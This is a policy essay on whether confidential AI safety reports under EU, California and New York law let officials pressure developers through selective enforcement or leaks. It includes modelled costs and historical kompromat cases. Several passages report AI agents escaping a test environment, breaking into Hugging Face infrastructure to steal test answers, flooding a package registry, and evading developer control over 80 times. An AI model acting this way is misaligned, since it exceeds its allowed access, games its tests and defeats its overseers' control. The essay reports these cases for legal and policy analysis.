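# Selective enforcement and strategic leaks based on AI developers' confidential safety reports

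## The claim and the reporting rules it concerns

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, give governments a growing number of confidential documents about the dangers of those models. These safety reports may describe an incident, assess a risk, or record that the company departed from its safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. The European Union has required some of these reports since August 2025 and California since January 2026, and New York will start doing so in January 2027.

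Companies also make voluntary promises to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists two such promises. Anthropic promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 standard. Google DeepMind said it "aims to share information" with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a material risk that the company had not mitigated. Both promises depend on a risk threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

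Officials want these reports so that they can learn of a danger early enough to act. Some people see a second use for them. An official who holds a company's own account of its failures could bring it out when the company criticises the government and leave it in the drawer when the company behaves. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety reports contain many potential violations (recorded facts that an official could plausibly treat as a breach of law, but need not), along with facts that would merely embarrass the company.
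2. The public cannot see the reports.
3. Officials choose which potential violations to pursue and, in practice, which facts to reveal.
4. Some officials will make those choices according to a company's political loyalty.

If all this is true, reporting gives officials leverage over what developers say and do. A developer can feel this pressure without being threatened, because it knows what is in its own file.

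Strategic leaks depend on the reports being confidential, but selective enforcement does not. If the reports were public, officials could still go after critics and spare friends, although other people could then compare the two.

### An everyday example

Suppose a town requires every restaurant to send the health inspector a weekly log of its refrigerator temperatures, which the town keeps confidential. Staff leave doors open, so nearly every log has a few readings above the legal limit. The inspector can fine the owner, warn her or do nothing, a freedom called enforcement discretion. Health departments need this discretion because none has the staff to pursue every violation, and an inspector who starts with the worst kitchens is using it well.

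Now suppose one owner criticises the mayor in the local paper, and the inspector fines her for readings that he overlooks in the restaurant next door. This is selective enforcement, which means treating similar breaches differently because of who committed them or what that person said. It is also retaliation, which is official action against someone because of their protected speech. The inspector could instead give her log to a reporter, so that her customers learn about her refrigerator but not her neighbour's, or let her know that he might. Either would be a strategic leak, an unauthorised release of confidential information that an official makes or threatens to make to influence or punish someone.

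Her readings really were too high, so the fine looks lawful. The logs that would show how the inspector treated everyone else are in his cabinet.

### Who has made the argument about AI

Writers on AI have mostly made the argument in pieces, and often about powers other than reporting. The closest version is in *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a scenario of future AI development that its writers cross-posted to the forum LessWrong. It describes a biased regulator that punishes companies it dislikes, and then a company that alleges such bias when the regulator was only doing its job. To help the public and courts tell the two cases apart, the plan proposes publishing nearly all frontier AI research, and adds that weaker forms of openness would help less. Secrecy can therefore protect a company that falsely claims persecution as well as a biased regulator. The plan acknowledges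 a drawback, which is that companies may stop doing safety research if they cannot hide the embarrassing results it produces.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), policy analyst Dean Ball and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned that only the companies and the top of the US government might know about highly capable systems. They called this imbalance "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government". They wanted the public to learn when a developer first observes a major new capability, but they did not discuss files of possible offences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) addresses misuse more directly, warning that a government body monitoring AI chips could gain extensive information about companies and use it for control beyond what safety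 requires.

Other critics are concerned with government approval of models. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argued that if the White House reviews models before release, it can extract concessions from developers because it can block their revenue. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that critics likewise feared officials would use safety reviews to press companies for favours. These warnings apply only partly to safety reports, because an official who withholds approval stops a product immediately, whereas an official with a damaging report still has to find a way to use it. Loesel is content for developers to keep sharing models voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body.

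The least disputed of the four premises is that officials have wide discretion. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a federal approach built on interventions in particular companies, with few published standards. On enforcement, National Law Review similarly observed that AI companies face few settled rules specific to AI, but several possible investigators with overlapping legal theories. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the policy analyst Neil Chilson's view that such informal decisions favour the well connected.

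It is harder to tell whether officials choose which companies to act against based on loyalty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, has argued in court that the Pentagon acted against Anthropic to punish an uncooperative company. But that dispute arose from contract talks, not from a safety report.

### The case for confidential reporting

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, give a detailed defence of confidential reporting to governments. They want reports to alert officials and developers to new risks, push careless developers towards better practice, and give policymakers enough information to regulate sensibly. Publication, they argue, would hinder these aims. Rivals could exploit commercial details, and news of an incident could damage the company that admitted it. Disclosure could also create legal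 liability, and a duty to hand over test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. Malicious actors could also use a detailed account of a model's hazardous abilities.

They propose giving different recipients different information. Governments would receive the most, including how a developer trains its models. Other developers and independent experts would receive material on risks and safeguards, with the company's name removed where naming it could do harm. Government agencies with adequate security would get the name. This protects a developer well against competitors, but it gives the identifying details to the same agencies that critics worry about.

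Kolt and colleagues list misuse by the intended recipients among the hazards, and they say that a government recipient should be independent and motivated to act impartially. They say less about how to keep it that way. A developer could share its most sensitive material only with certain agencies, and a legal safe harbour could shield companies from liability arising from their reports. A safe harbour would limit selective enforcement but would do nothing to prevent leaks.

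Disclosure is both more important and riskier for internal models, which companies use themselves before or instead of releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favours more openness about these models but accepts that disclosure could expose a company's working methods to competitors. Disclosure could also help adversaries, or a misaligned model, get round the safeguards.

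Many supporters of reporting now want the law to require it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected voluntary sharing with the federal government to prove insufficient as the downsides of openness grow. After a run of incidents in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary reports had already proved insufficient. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, pairs reporting duties with secure channels for disclosure. These writers see governments' lack of information as the present danger.

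### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission is also the sole enforcer of these rules, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. Under the timetable that legislators adopted in 2024, the duties apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

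Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and others have signed. Signatories also send the AI Office the results of model evaluations. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that they can expect "increased trust". It is using its enforcement discretion openly, because it has announced that it will treat signatories more gently, and any provider can sign.

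Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep the information it receives confidential. However, Article 78(5) allows it to share that information with regulators outside the EU, so US regulators may see a report submitted to the Commission.

How much the AI Office learns depends a good deal on the developer. OpenAI told the AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of uploads. LawAI attributes the difference at least partly to uncertainty about what counts as a serious incident under the Act. If officials do misuse reports, this uncertainty also affects how exposed each developer is, because one that interprets its duties broadly gives officials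 more information than one that interprets them narrowly.

### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General enforces the law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

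A California incident report is short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. LawAI complains that the state cannot demand a technical investigation or a follow-up, and that most categories of incident count only once someone has been hurt. Under the current rules, these reports therefore give little support to the claim that officials hold a long list of potential violations.

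Two other kinds of document may contain more information. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, send the state quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Employees can also report dangers or breaches of the law to the Attorney General, and the company does not control what they write.

All of these documents are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request. But the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list omits the risk that a recipient will use a report for political ends, although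 the Governor and legislators are elected politicians. The state must guard the internal-use summaries more closely, limiting access to staff with a specific need to know, and LawAI finds no authority to share them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), and the state Attorney General will enforce most of the law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company may therefore have to give its account of an incident before it understands what went wrong. It can amend the report later, but the state keeps the first version.

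New York also allows information to be shared more widely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the reports are exempt from public disclosure but that the DFS office may share them with other government bodies at its discretion. According to Wiley, the office may also share the quarterly summaries, including with the Attorney General. The official who decides whether to sue can therefore receive the summaries, which are more revealing than the reports, directly from the office.

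| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | AI Office of the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | New office in DFS |
| Deadline for incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Regular risk documents | Evaluation results, under the Code | Quarterly summaries on internal use | Quarterly summaries on internal use |
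| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General; DFS office for company disclosure statements |
| Public access | Confidential under Article 78 | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public disclosure |
| Others who may receive reports | Regulators abroad, including in the US | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, including the Attorney General |

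California's first yearly report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's series begins a year later. Both states' reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so readers will be able to learn roughly what kinds of incident occurred, but not whether the state treated two named companies alike.

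California may soon collect much more information from developers. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, announced in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include wider incident reporting and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. LawAI has proposed that developers also report near misses and that the state be able to compel records and testimony. Legislators have enacted none of these proposals. Each would help officials catch real dangers but would also add to the material that the sceptics worry about.

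### The federal position

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers to report safety incidents. An executive order from President Biden had required them to share safety test results, but President Trump rescinded it within hours of returning to office, according to Loesel. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in September that none of the eleven bills, including one with incident-reporting requirements, had reached the House floor. Federal officials work mainly through voluntary arrangements and executive action, including the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), the White House AI task force formed in autumn 2026.

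*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, stop a release. The department would then have both the inside information and the power over revenue that Loesel fears.

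None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but a federal statute could still change who receives the reports. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies California's. The federal rule does not have to require a copy for the state, so incident reports that now go to California could in future go only to the federal government.

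## How an entry in a safety report becomes a potential violation

A safety report exposes a developer to a penalty only if an entry in it points to a breach of a legal duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four such breaches by a large developer: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists the same four breaches, which do not include building a dangerous model or having an accident with one.

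### What the reports contain

California and New York ask for the same four facts about a critical safety incident. Other documents cover risks inside the company and the results of tests on new models.

| Entry | What the developer records | What breach it could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report: date | When the incident happened | A late report |
| Incident report: reasons | Why the event meets the legal definition | Failure to report similar events earlier |
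| Incident report: short statement | What happened | A skipped safeguard, or a false public assurance |
| Incident report: internal use | Whether the company was using the model itself | A gap in the quarterly summaries |
| Quarterly summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Departure from the framework's rules on internal use |
| Published report on a new model | Risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | A missing test, or release without a promised safeguard |
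| EU model report | Test results, safeguards and reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Incomplete or misleading information |

Both states' deadlines run from when the developer learned of the incident. Reports do not have to state when that was, so an official who suspects delay cannot tell from the incident's date whether the report was late and has to find out when the staff knew.

The results of assessments against risk thresholds are mostly public in the United States, because both states require large developers to publish a summary of them with each new model. A company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full text for five years.

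In Europe, more of this material goes to officials privately. CIO Dive noted, when OpenAI published a framework that follows the Code of Practice, that the Code requires technical documentation for EU officials to review. A signatory's model report explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If those conditions later arise and the company carries on, an official can cite the company's own reasoning as evidence against it.

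Neither state requires a developer to report that it broke its own framework, so officials have to infer a departure from other documents or hear of it from an employee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California law protects any employee who reports such a departure to the authorities with reasonable cause. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's DFS office may impose additional reporting requirements, so the state could ask companies about departures directly.

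### Departing from one's own framework

Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, said of developers in an interview with Forlini (2026) for *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

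Crossing a risk threshold is not normally a breach. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, had reached "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. The company would be in breach only if it had promised a particular safeguard at that level and left it out.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of roughly this in February, over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached the "high" level of cyber risk, but that OpenAI did not appear to have added the protections against deception and sabotage that its framework prescribed. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the protections applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said this model lacked. Whether an official sees a potential violation therefore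 depends on whose reading of the framework they accept.

A second complaint, in September, depended less on interpretation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet its legal obligations, covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI said it would give each new model a tier from one to three for each risk. According to Forlini, it then assigned no tiers when it released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

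SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. An Attorney General who agreed with the Midas Project could count one violation overall, one for each of the three releases, or one for each of the twelve missing tiers (four per release). The maximum penalty on the same facts would then be $1 million, $3 million or $12 million.

Companies can limit this exposure by promising less. A vague commitment is hard to break, and a developer may loosen an existing one if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. New York leaves slightly less room for vagueness because its law requires developers to describe their approach "in detail" and California's does not, though Morrison Foerster calls the two states' framework requirements identical. Ziosi lists the right level of detail among the questions that California still has to settle. More detail helps the public hold a company to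 its commitments, but it also gives officials more commitments to check.

### False or misleading statements

Both states prohibit a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about how the developer manages it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. The text does not restrict these rules to public statements, so a confidential summary that plays down a risk could itself be a breach.

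This part of the rule applies only to misleading claims about catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. A misleading claim about a smaller danger isn't covered, though it might still misstate the company's compliance with its framework.

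The company has a defence if it made the statement "in good faith" and the statement was "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest belief is not enough if the company had no reasonable basis for it. Officials, and eventually a court, have to decide what was reasonable given what people knew about AI at the time.

The defence covers only statements. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI could invoke it for saying that it had followed its framework, because it had a reason for reading the wording as it did, but not for leaving out a safeguard that the framework actually required. The company's good faith might persuade an official to seek less money or not to sue, but that would be at the official's discretion.

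### Late and missing reports

Apart from incidents that have caused actual harm, a developer must report only those in which a model "uses deceptive techniques" against the developer to get round controls or monitoring. Such deception is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these words to the July break-in at Hugging Face:

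- **Deception.** OpenAI's models got round their restrictions and stole the answers to a test, which could count as deceiving the company. They may also just have used every available means of solving the task, without trying to hide it.
- **The exception for tests.** The break-in happened during an evaluation of hacking ability. But OpenAI had apparently not designed the evaluation to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception arguably does not apply.
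- **Increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest element to satisfy, since nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited.

They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Pho (2026) went further in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, treating the incident as outside the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho the gap was a mistake.

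A developer facing such an incident has to decide whether to report it without being sure that the definition applies. If it stays silent, an official can later decide that the definition did apply and call the silence a violation. Reporting is legally safer, but it gives the official a more damaging document, because the developer has to explain in writing why its model's behaviour qualifies. That could mean stating that the model deceived the developer and increased the risk of a catastrophe.

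Guessing wrong will become riskier in January 2027, when the New York law and a similar one in Illinois take effect. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, so a developer that wrongly decides not to report one could miss three required reports.

### Contradicting what the company told the public

Officials can also use consumer-protection law, which does not depend on the AI statutes. If a developer tells customers that it tests its models securely, but its private records describe repeated escapes, an official can argue that the developer deceived them. The Federal Trade Commission, which opened an AI inquiry in 2026, enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and states have their own versions.

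California used this route against OpenAI. In August, the state Attorney General's Office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and in late September it served the subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

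The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws on its first page. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during testing while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company broke its internal policies. It also states that OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI responded that it had published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

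The figure of 80 is the closest example so far of the mechanism sceptics describe, because OpenAI gave officials an unflattering fact and they used it against the company in public. But it does not show that a routine safety report started the case. OpenAI gave the figure to an office that was already investigating a well-known incident, and the complaint accuses the company of withholding most of what investigators wanted.

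### Damaging entries that break no law

Much of the content of a safety report would embarrass a developer without exposing it to a fine. A developer might disclose in a quarterly summary that an internal model could help an attacker, that a safeguard failed in testing, or that its own experts disagreed about the danger. If it responded to these findings as its framework required, it complied with the law. A developer also complies when it reports an incident promptly and accurately, however alarming the incident is.

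This limits what an official can lawfully do with the file. LawAI observes that the California Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The realistic threat from this part of the file is a strategic leak, because its contents could alarm customers and investors even without a violation.

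An embarrassing incident can become a legal problem as officials learn more. Even if the incident breaks no rule, it may prompt an investigation, and investigators may then find a broken promise or a misleading statement. An official who wants to investigate a particular company can therefore find an entry useful even if it proves nothing by itself.

### The penalties

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
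| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California and New York, the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, which the Attorney General argues and a court decides. Only large developers can incur these penalties. In January 2026, LawAI counted only one publicly known company, OpenAI, that met California's definition of a large developer. When a law covers only one company, nobody can show selective enforcement by pointing to a competitor that the state treated better.

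New York also has a smaller penalty for paperwork failures. Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and privately held ones must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that the DFS office can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file the statement or correct false information in it. A fast-growing company could easily forget to update the list after selling shares. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and these may uncover lapses that a company would otherwise miss.

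European fines can be much larger. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which gives a careful developer a defence that the American framework rules do not spell out. The same article also lets the Commission fine developers that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information.

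### How quickly small lapses add up

Even a conscientious developer might have a potential violation on file, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company's framework contains 40 commitments that apply to every release, such as running a particular test or getting a senior manager's approval. If the company releases six models a year, it has 40 × 6 = 240 chances a year to miss a commitment. Suppose also that it has a 97% chance of meeting each commitment each time.

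The expected number of lapses is 240 × 0.03, or about seven a year. The chance of a year with none is 0.97^240, which is about 0.07%, or one year in 1,500. If an Attorney General treated seven lapses as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $7 million in California, and $19 million in New York if only one of them counted as a first violation.

The 0.07% assumes that missing one commitment doesn't change the chance of missing another, but lapses often share a cause. A team that misreads a commitment may break it in every release, as the Midas Project says happened with OpenAI's risk tiers. If the company either keeps each commitment in all six releases or breaks it in all six, the chance of a year without lapses rises to about 30%. If a rushed release breaks all 40 commitments and a careful one breaks none, the chance rises to 83%. The average is about seven lapses a year in all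 three cases, but lapses that share a cause are concentrated in fewer years.

The result also depends heavily on the 97% reliability figure. If lapses are independent, the company would have a clean year 79% of the time at 99.9% reliability, and would need about 99.7% for an even chance of one.

Officials would also never learn of many lapses, because companies do not have to report them. If only one independent lapse in ten appeared in a document the government received, a company with 97% reliability would still have no lapses on file in about half of all years.

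## How choosing which violations to pursue rewards and punishes

A company with potential violations on file has a reason to stay quiet if officials treat their critics more harshly than their friends. If officials treat both alike, the company may still be fined, but staying quiet would not reduce that risk.

*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) uses a standard economic model, taken from the economist Gary Becker, in which a firm obeys a rule if obeying costs no more than the expected penalty, which is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to criticise officials.

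### What criticism costs

Suppose a developer has V potential violations on file. Officials act on each one with probability q_critic if the developer criticises them and q_friend if it does not, and each action costs the developer an amount C. By criticising officials, it raises its expected costs by:

V × (q_critic − q_friend) × C

The developer stays silent if this is more than speaking is worth to it. Speaking might be worth $10 million, for example, if it would help defeat a bill that would cost the company that much.

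This example uses invented numbers for violations, enforcement rates and the value of speaking. Let V be 7, roughly the yearly number of lapses by the imaginary company in the previous section, and suppose that officials act on 20% of a critic's violations but only 2% of a friend's. If each action costs the company $1 million, the maximum fine in California, then criticism costs it an average of 7 × (0.20 − 0.02) × $1 million, or $1.26 million, a year. The fines apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, so this is at most about 0.25% of a year's revenue. A company that valued speaking at $10 million would still speak despite the expected fines.

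More aggressive officials could do little to change this. If they pursued all seven violations by a critic and none by a friend, and won the maximum fine every time, the critic would pay $7 million in California and $19 million in New York. Capped fines alone therefore give officials little leverage over a large developer. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) describes the same weakness in ordinary law enforcement, where limits on fines make it hard to deter large corporations from breaking the law.

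But an enforcement action can cost far more than the fine. Customers may cancel contracts, investors may sue, and the company may have to delay a share offering. If these losses bring C to $50 million, criticism costs $63 million. The company that valued speaking at $10 million would stay silent once C passed about $8 million.

The $63 million estimate holds only if each further action does as much damage as the first. That is unlikely, because some losses, such as a delayed share offering or a lost customer, happen only once. Suppose instead that a company loses $50 million in total whether officials pursue one violation or all seven. If officials decide on each violation separately, a critic has a 79% chance of facing at least one action (1 − 0.8^7) and a friend has a 13% chance (1 − 0.98^7). Criticism then raises a company's expected loss by about $33 million.

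| Invented assumption about costs | Expected cost to a friend | Expected cost to a critic | Cost of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for each action | $0.14 million | $1.4 million | $1.26 million |
| $50 million for each action | $7 million | $70 million | $63 million |
| $50 million once, if officials act at all | $6.6 million | $39.5 million | $33 million |

European fines are an exception because the cap rises with turnover. At the same probabilities, if one violation exposed a company to the €600 million maximum in the previous section's example, criticism would cost it an expected €108 million, not counting lost business.

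### Why nobody has to make a threat

A developer can estimate both probabilities by watching what happens to other companies. In *Unwritten rules*, Ledeneva (2001) described a system of this kind in Russia. Before the tax reforms of the time, a firm's combined taxes could exceed 100% of its revenue, so firms had to evade some of them to survive. The authorities could not prosecute everyone. They left punishment "suspended", meaning they could impose it at any time, and chose whom to punish for reasons outside the law. Businesses learned that breaking an unwritten rule could lead officials to enforce the written ones, which made the unwritten rules more important to obey.

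Ledeneva contrasts the media owner Vladimir Gusinskii, who became the first target of a campaign against the oligarchs in the summer of 2000, with Roman Abramovich, who meanwhile completed a merger that gave his group three-quarters of Russia's aluminium production. Moscow observers noted that investigators pursued corruption allegations almost exclusively against known opponents of the Kremlin. Other businessmen could have concluded, without an official telling them, that opposing the Kremlin made them more likely to be investigated.

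Threats in Ukraine were more direct. *Kompromat* (Choy, 2020) quotes a secret 1999 recording, published by the political scientist Keith Darden, in which President Leonid Kuchma discussed the coming elections and wanted a tax officer to tell the head of every collective farm, "you understand clearly how much material we have on you". In Darden's account, Ukraine's leaders tolerated and even encouraged corruption among the elite while the tax ministry, interior ministry and secret police kept files on it. The leaders used the files as blackmail when they wanted obedience. People who consistently complied could usually continue their corruption, although the state sometimes took a share of the proceeds.

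Kuchma probably had to be explicit because he wanted a specific number of votes from each farm. An official who only wants a company to stop complaining can let the company infer that.

Russian firms broke the law because they could not afford to obey it, and Ukrainian leaders encouraged the offences they recorded. California and New York, by contrast, let developers write most of their own commitments, so a developer can keep V low by promising only what it can deliver. It may still have some lapses, but nobody designed the rules to produce them.

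Choy argues that a government willing to blackmail people gains more from collecting evidence of real crimes than from threatening anyone it likes, because citizens want to see lawbreakers punished. If the government reveals a real crime, it can impose a heavier punishment than the public would tolerate against an innocent person. In his model, the extra punishment is π = rβ, where r is the strength of the public's desire for retribution and β is the government's ability to broadcast the evidence. The government can demand money or political support worth up to π for keeping quiet.

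This explains why a true entry in a safety report could be useful to an official who already dislikes a developer. The entry gives the public a reason to support punishing the developer. Choy also finds that a government may spend heavily on police who gather evidence without deterring crime. Officials who receive safety reports avoid much of that expense because developers write the reports. But the blackmailing government he describes cares only about extracting as much as it can from its citizens, and few officials in a democracy have only that aim.

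### How leniency works as a reward

Officials can create the same pressure by going easy on friends, without punishing anyone unusually harshly. Suppose they normally act on 20% of violations. If they keep that rate for critics and reduce it to 2% for friends, criticism still costs $1.26 million in the first example. The critic would find it hard to point to anything improper in its own case, because it receives ordinary treatment.

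*Regulatory dealing* (1999), by Heyes and Neil Rickman, shows how an agency can get a firm to obey one rule by ignoring its breach of another. Suppose a firm must obey two environmental rules. Obeying each costs $15, and the maximum fine for breaking each is $10. If the agency fines every breach, the firm breaks both rules and pays $20. If the agency instead offers to ignore one breach in return for obedience to the other rule, the firm accepts, because it then pays only $15.

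Heyes and Rickman present this as a sensible strategy for a regulator with weak penalties. A corrupt official could offer a similar deal, ignoring both breaches if the firm stays out of politics. The firm would accept if political activity was worth less to it than the $20 it would save in fines.

Leniency can also increase the pressure on firms over time. In a model by the economist Winston Harrington, which Heyes summarises, a regulator forgives violations by firms that passed their last inspection and imposes the maximum penalty on those that failed. By complying, a firm in the second group avoids a fine now and returns to the lenient group for the next round. Similarly, a developer that criticised officials might lose their goodwill for years. If it expected to lose it for four years, with seven new violations each year, the $1.26 million would become about $5 million.

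Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model in a laboratory by moving participants between groups with different inspection rates and fines. Participants changed their behaviour, but less sharply than the model predicts. Real developers are also unlikely to stop speaking out at an exact dollar figure. Some would soften their criticism well before that point, and others would speak regardless of the amount.

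Darden's later study, *The Integrity of Corrupt States* (2008), which combines data on 132 countries with a detailed look at Ukraine, found that leaders can use the same tolerated offence to reward and to punish officials. They let officials take bribes in return for obedience, and can use the record of those bribes to prosecute any who disobey. A state could use a lapse in a safety report similarly if it forgave the lapse but kept the power to act on it later.

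Most leniency isn't political, though. Heyes cites figures from Connecticut, where environmental regulators recorded about 800 violations in an average year and penalised only 21, with an average penalty of $221. A regulator that penalises so few violations may be short of staff, or may prefer to help firms improve.

### When silence is not worth buying

A developer gains from staying quiet only if officials keep their side of the bargain. Choy assumes that the government in his model can commit to a fixed demand, and suggests that concern for its reputation could keep it from asking for more. If it became known for demanding too much, people would stop committing crimes and it would lose the revenue. Elected officials in the United States have a harder time making such a commitment. A new attorney general may pursue violations that the last one overlooked, and a company that kept quiet would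 then have gained little from it.

Unreliable leniency matters more as the number of violations on file grows. In the version where the company loses $50 million once, the cost of criticism peaks at about $36 million, with 12 violations on file. With 40 violations it falls to about $22 million, because even a friendly company is then more likely than not to face some action. To keep the cost of criticism high, officials would have to forgive friendly companies almost without exception.

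Other enforcers can also weaken the bargain. Heyes notes that a regulator's promise not to enforce is worth less when private groups can sue polluters. California, New York and Illinois will each enforce their own AI law, and none of them can promise leniency from the others. If a developer had a 50% chance of losing the $50 million to another enforcer regardless of what it said, the cost of criticism would fall by half, from $33 million to about $16 million.

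The developer must also believe that officials would act against it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that threats are usually somewhat implausible because carrying them out would hurt the person who makes them. A frontier developer can afford years of litigation, and the officials' opponents would notice if the government lost. *Profitable Misconduct* notes that large companies can make enforcement too costly for governments with fewer resources. Heyes quotes William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, as saying he had to defend four out of five of his decisions in court.

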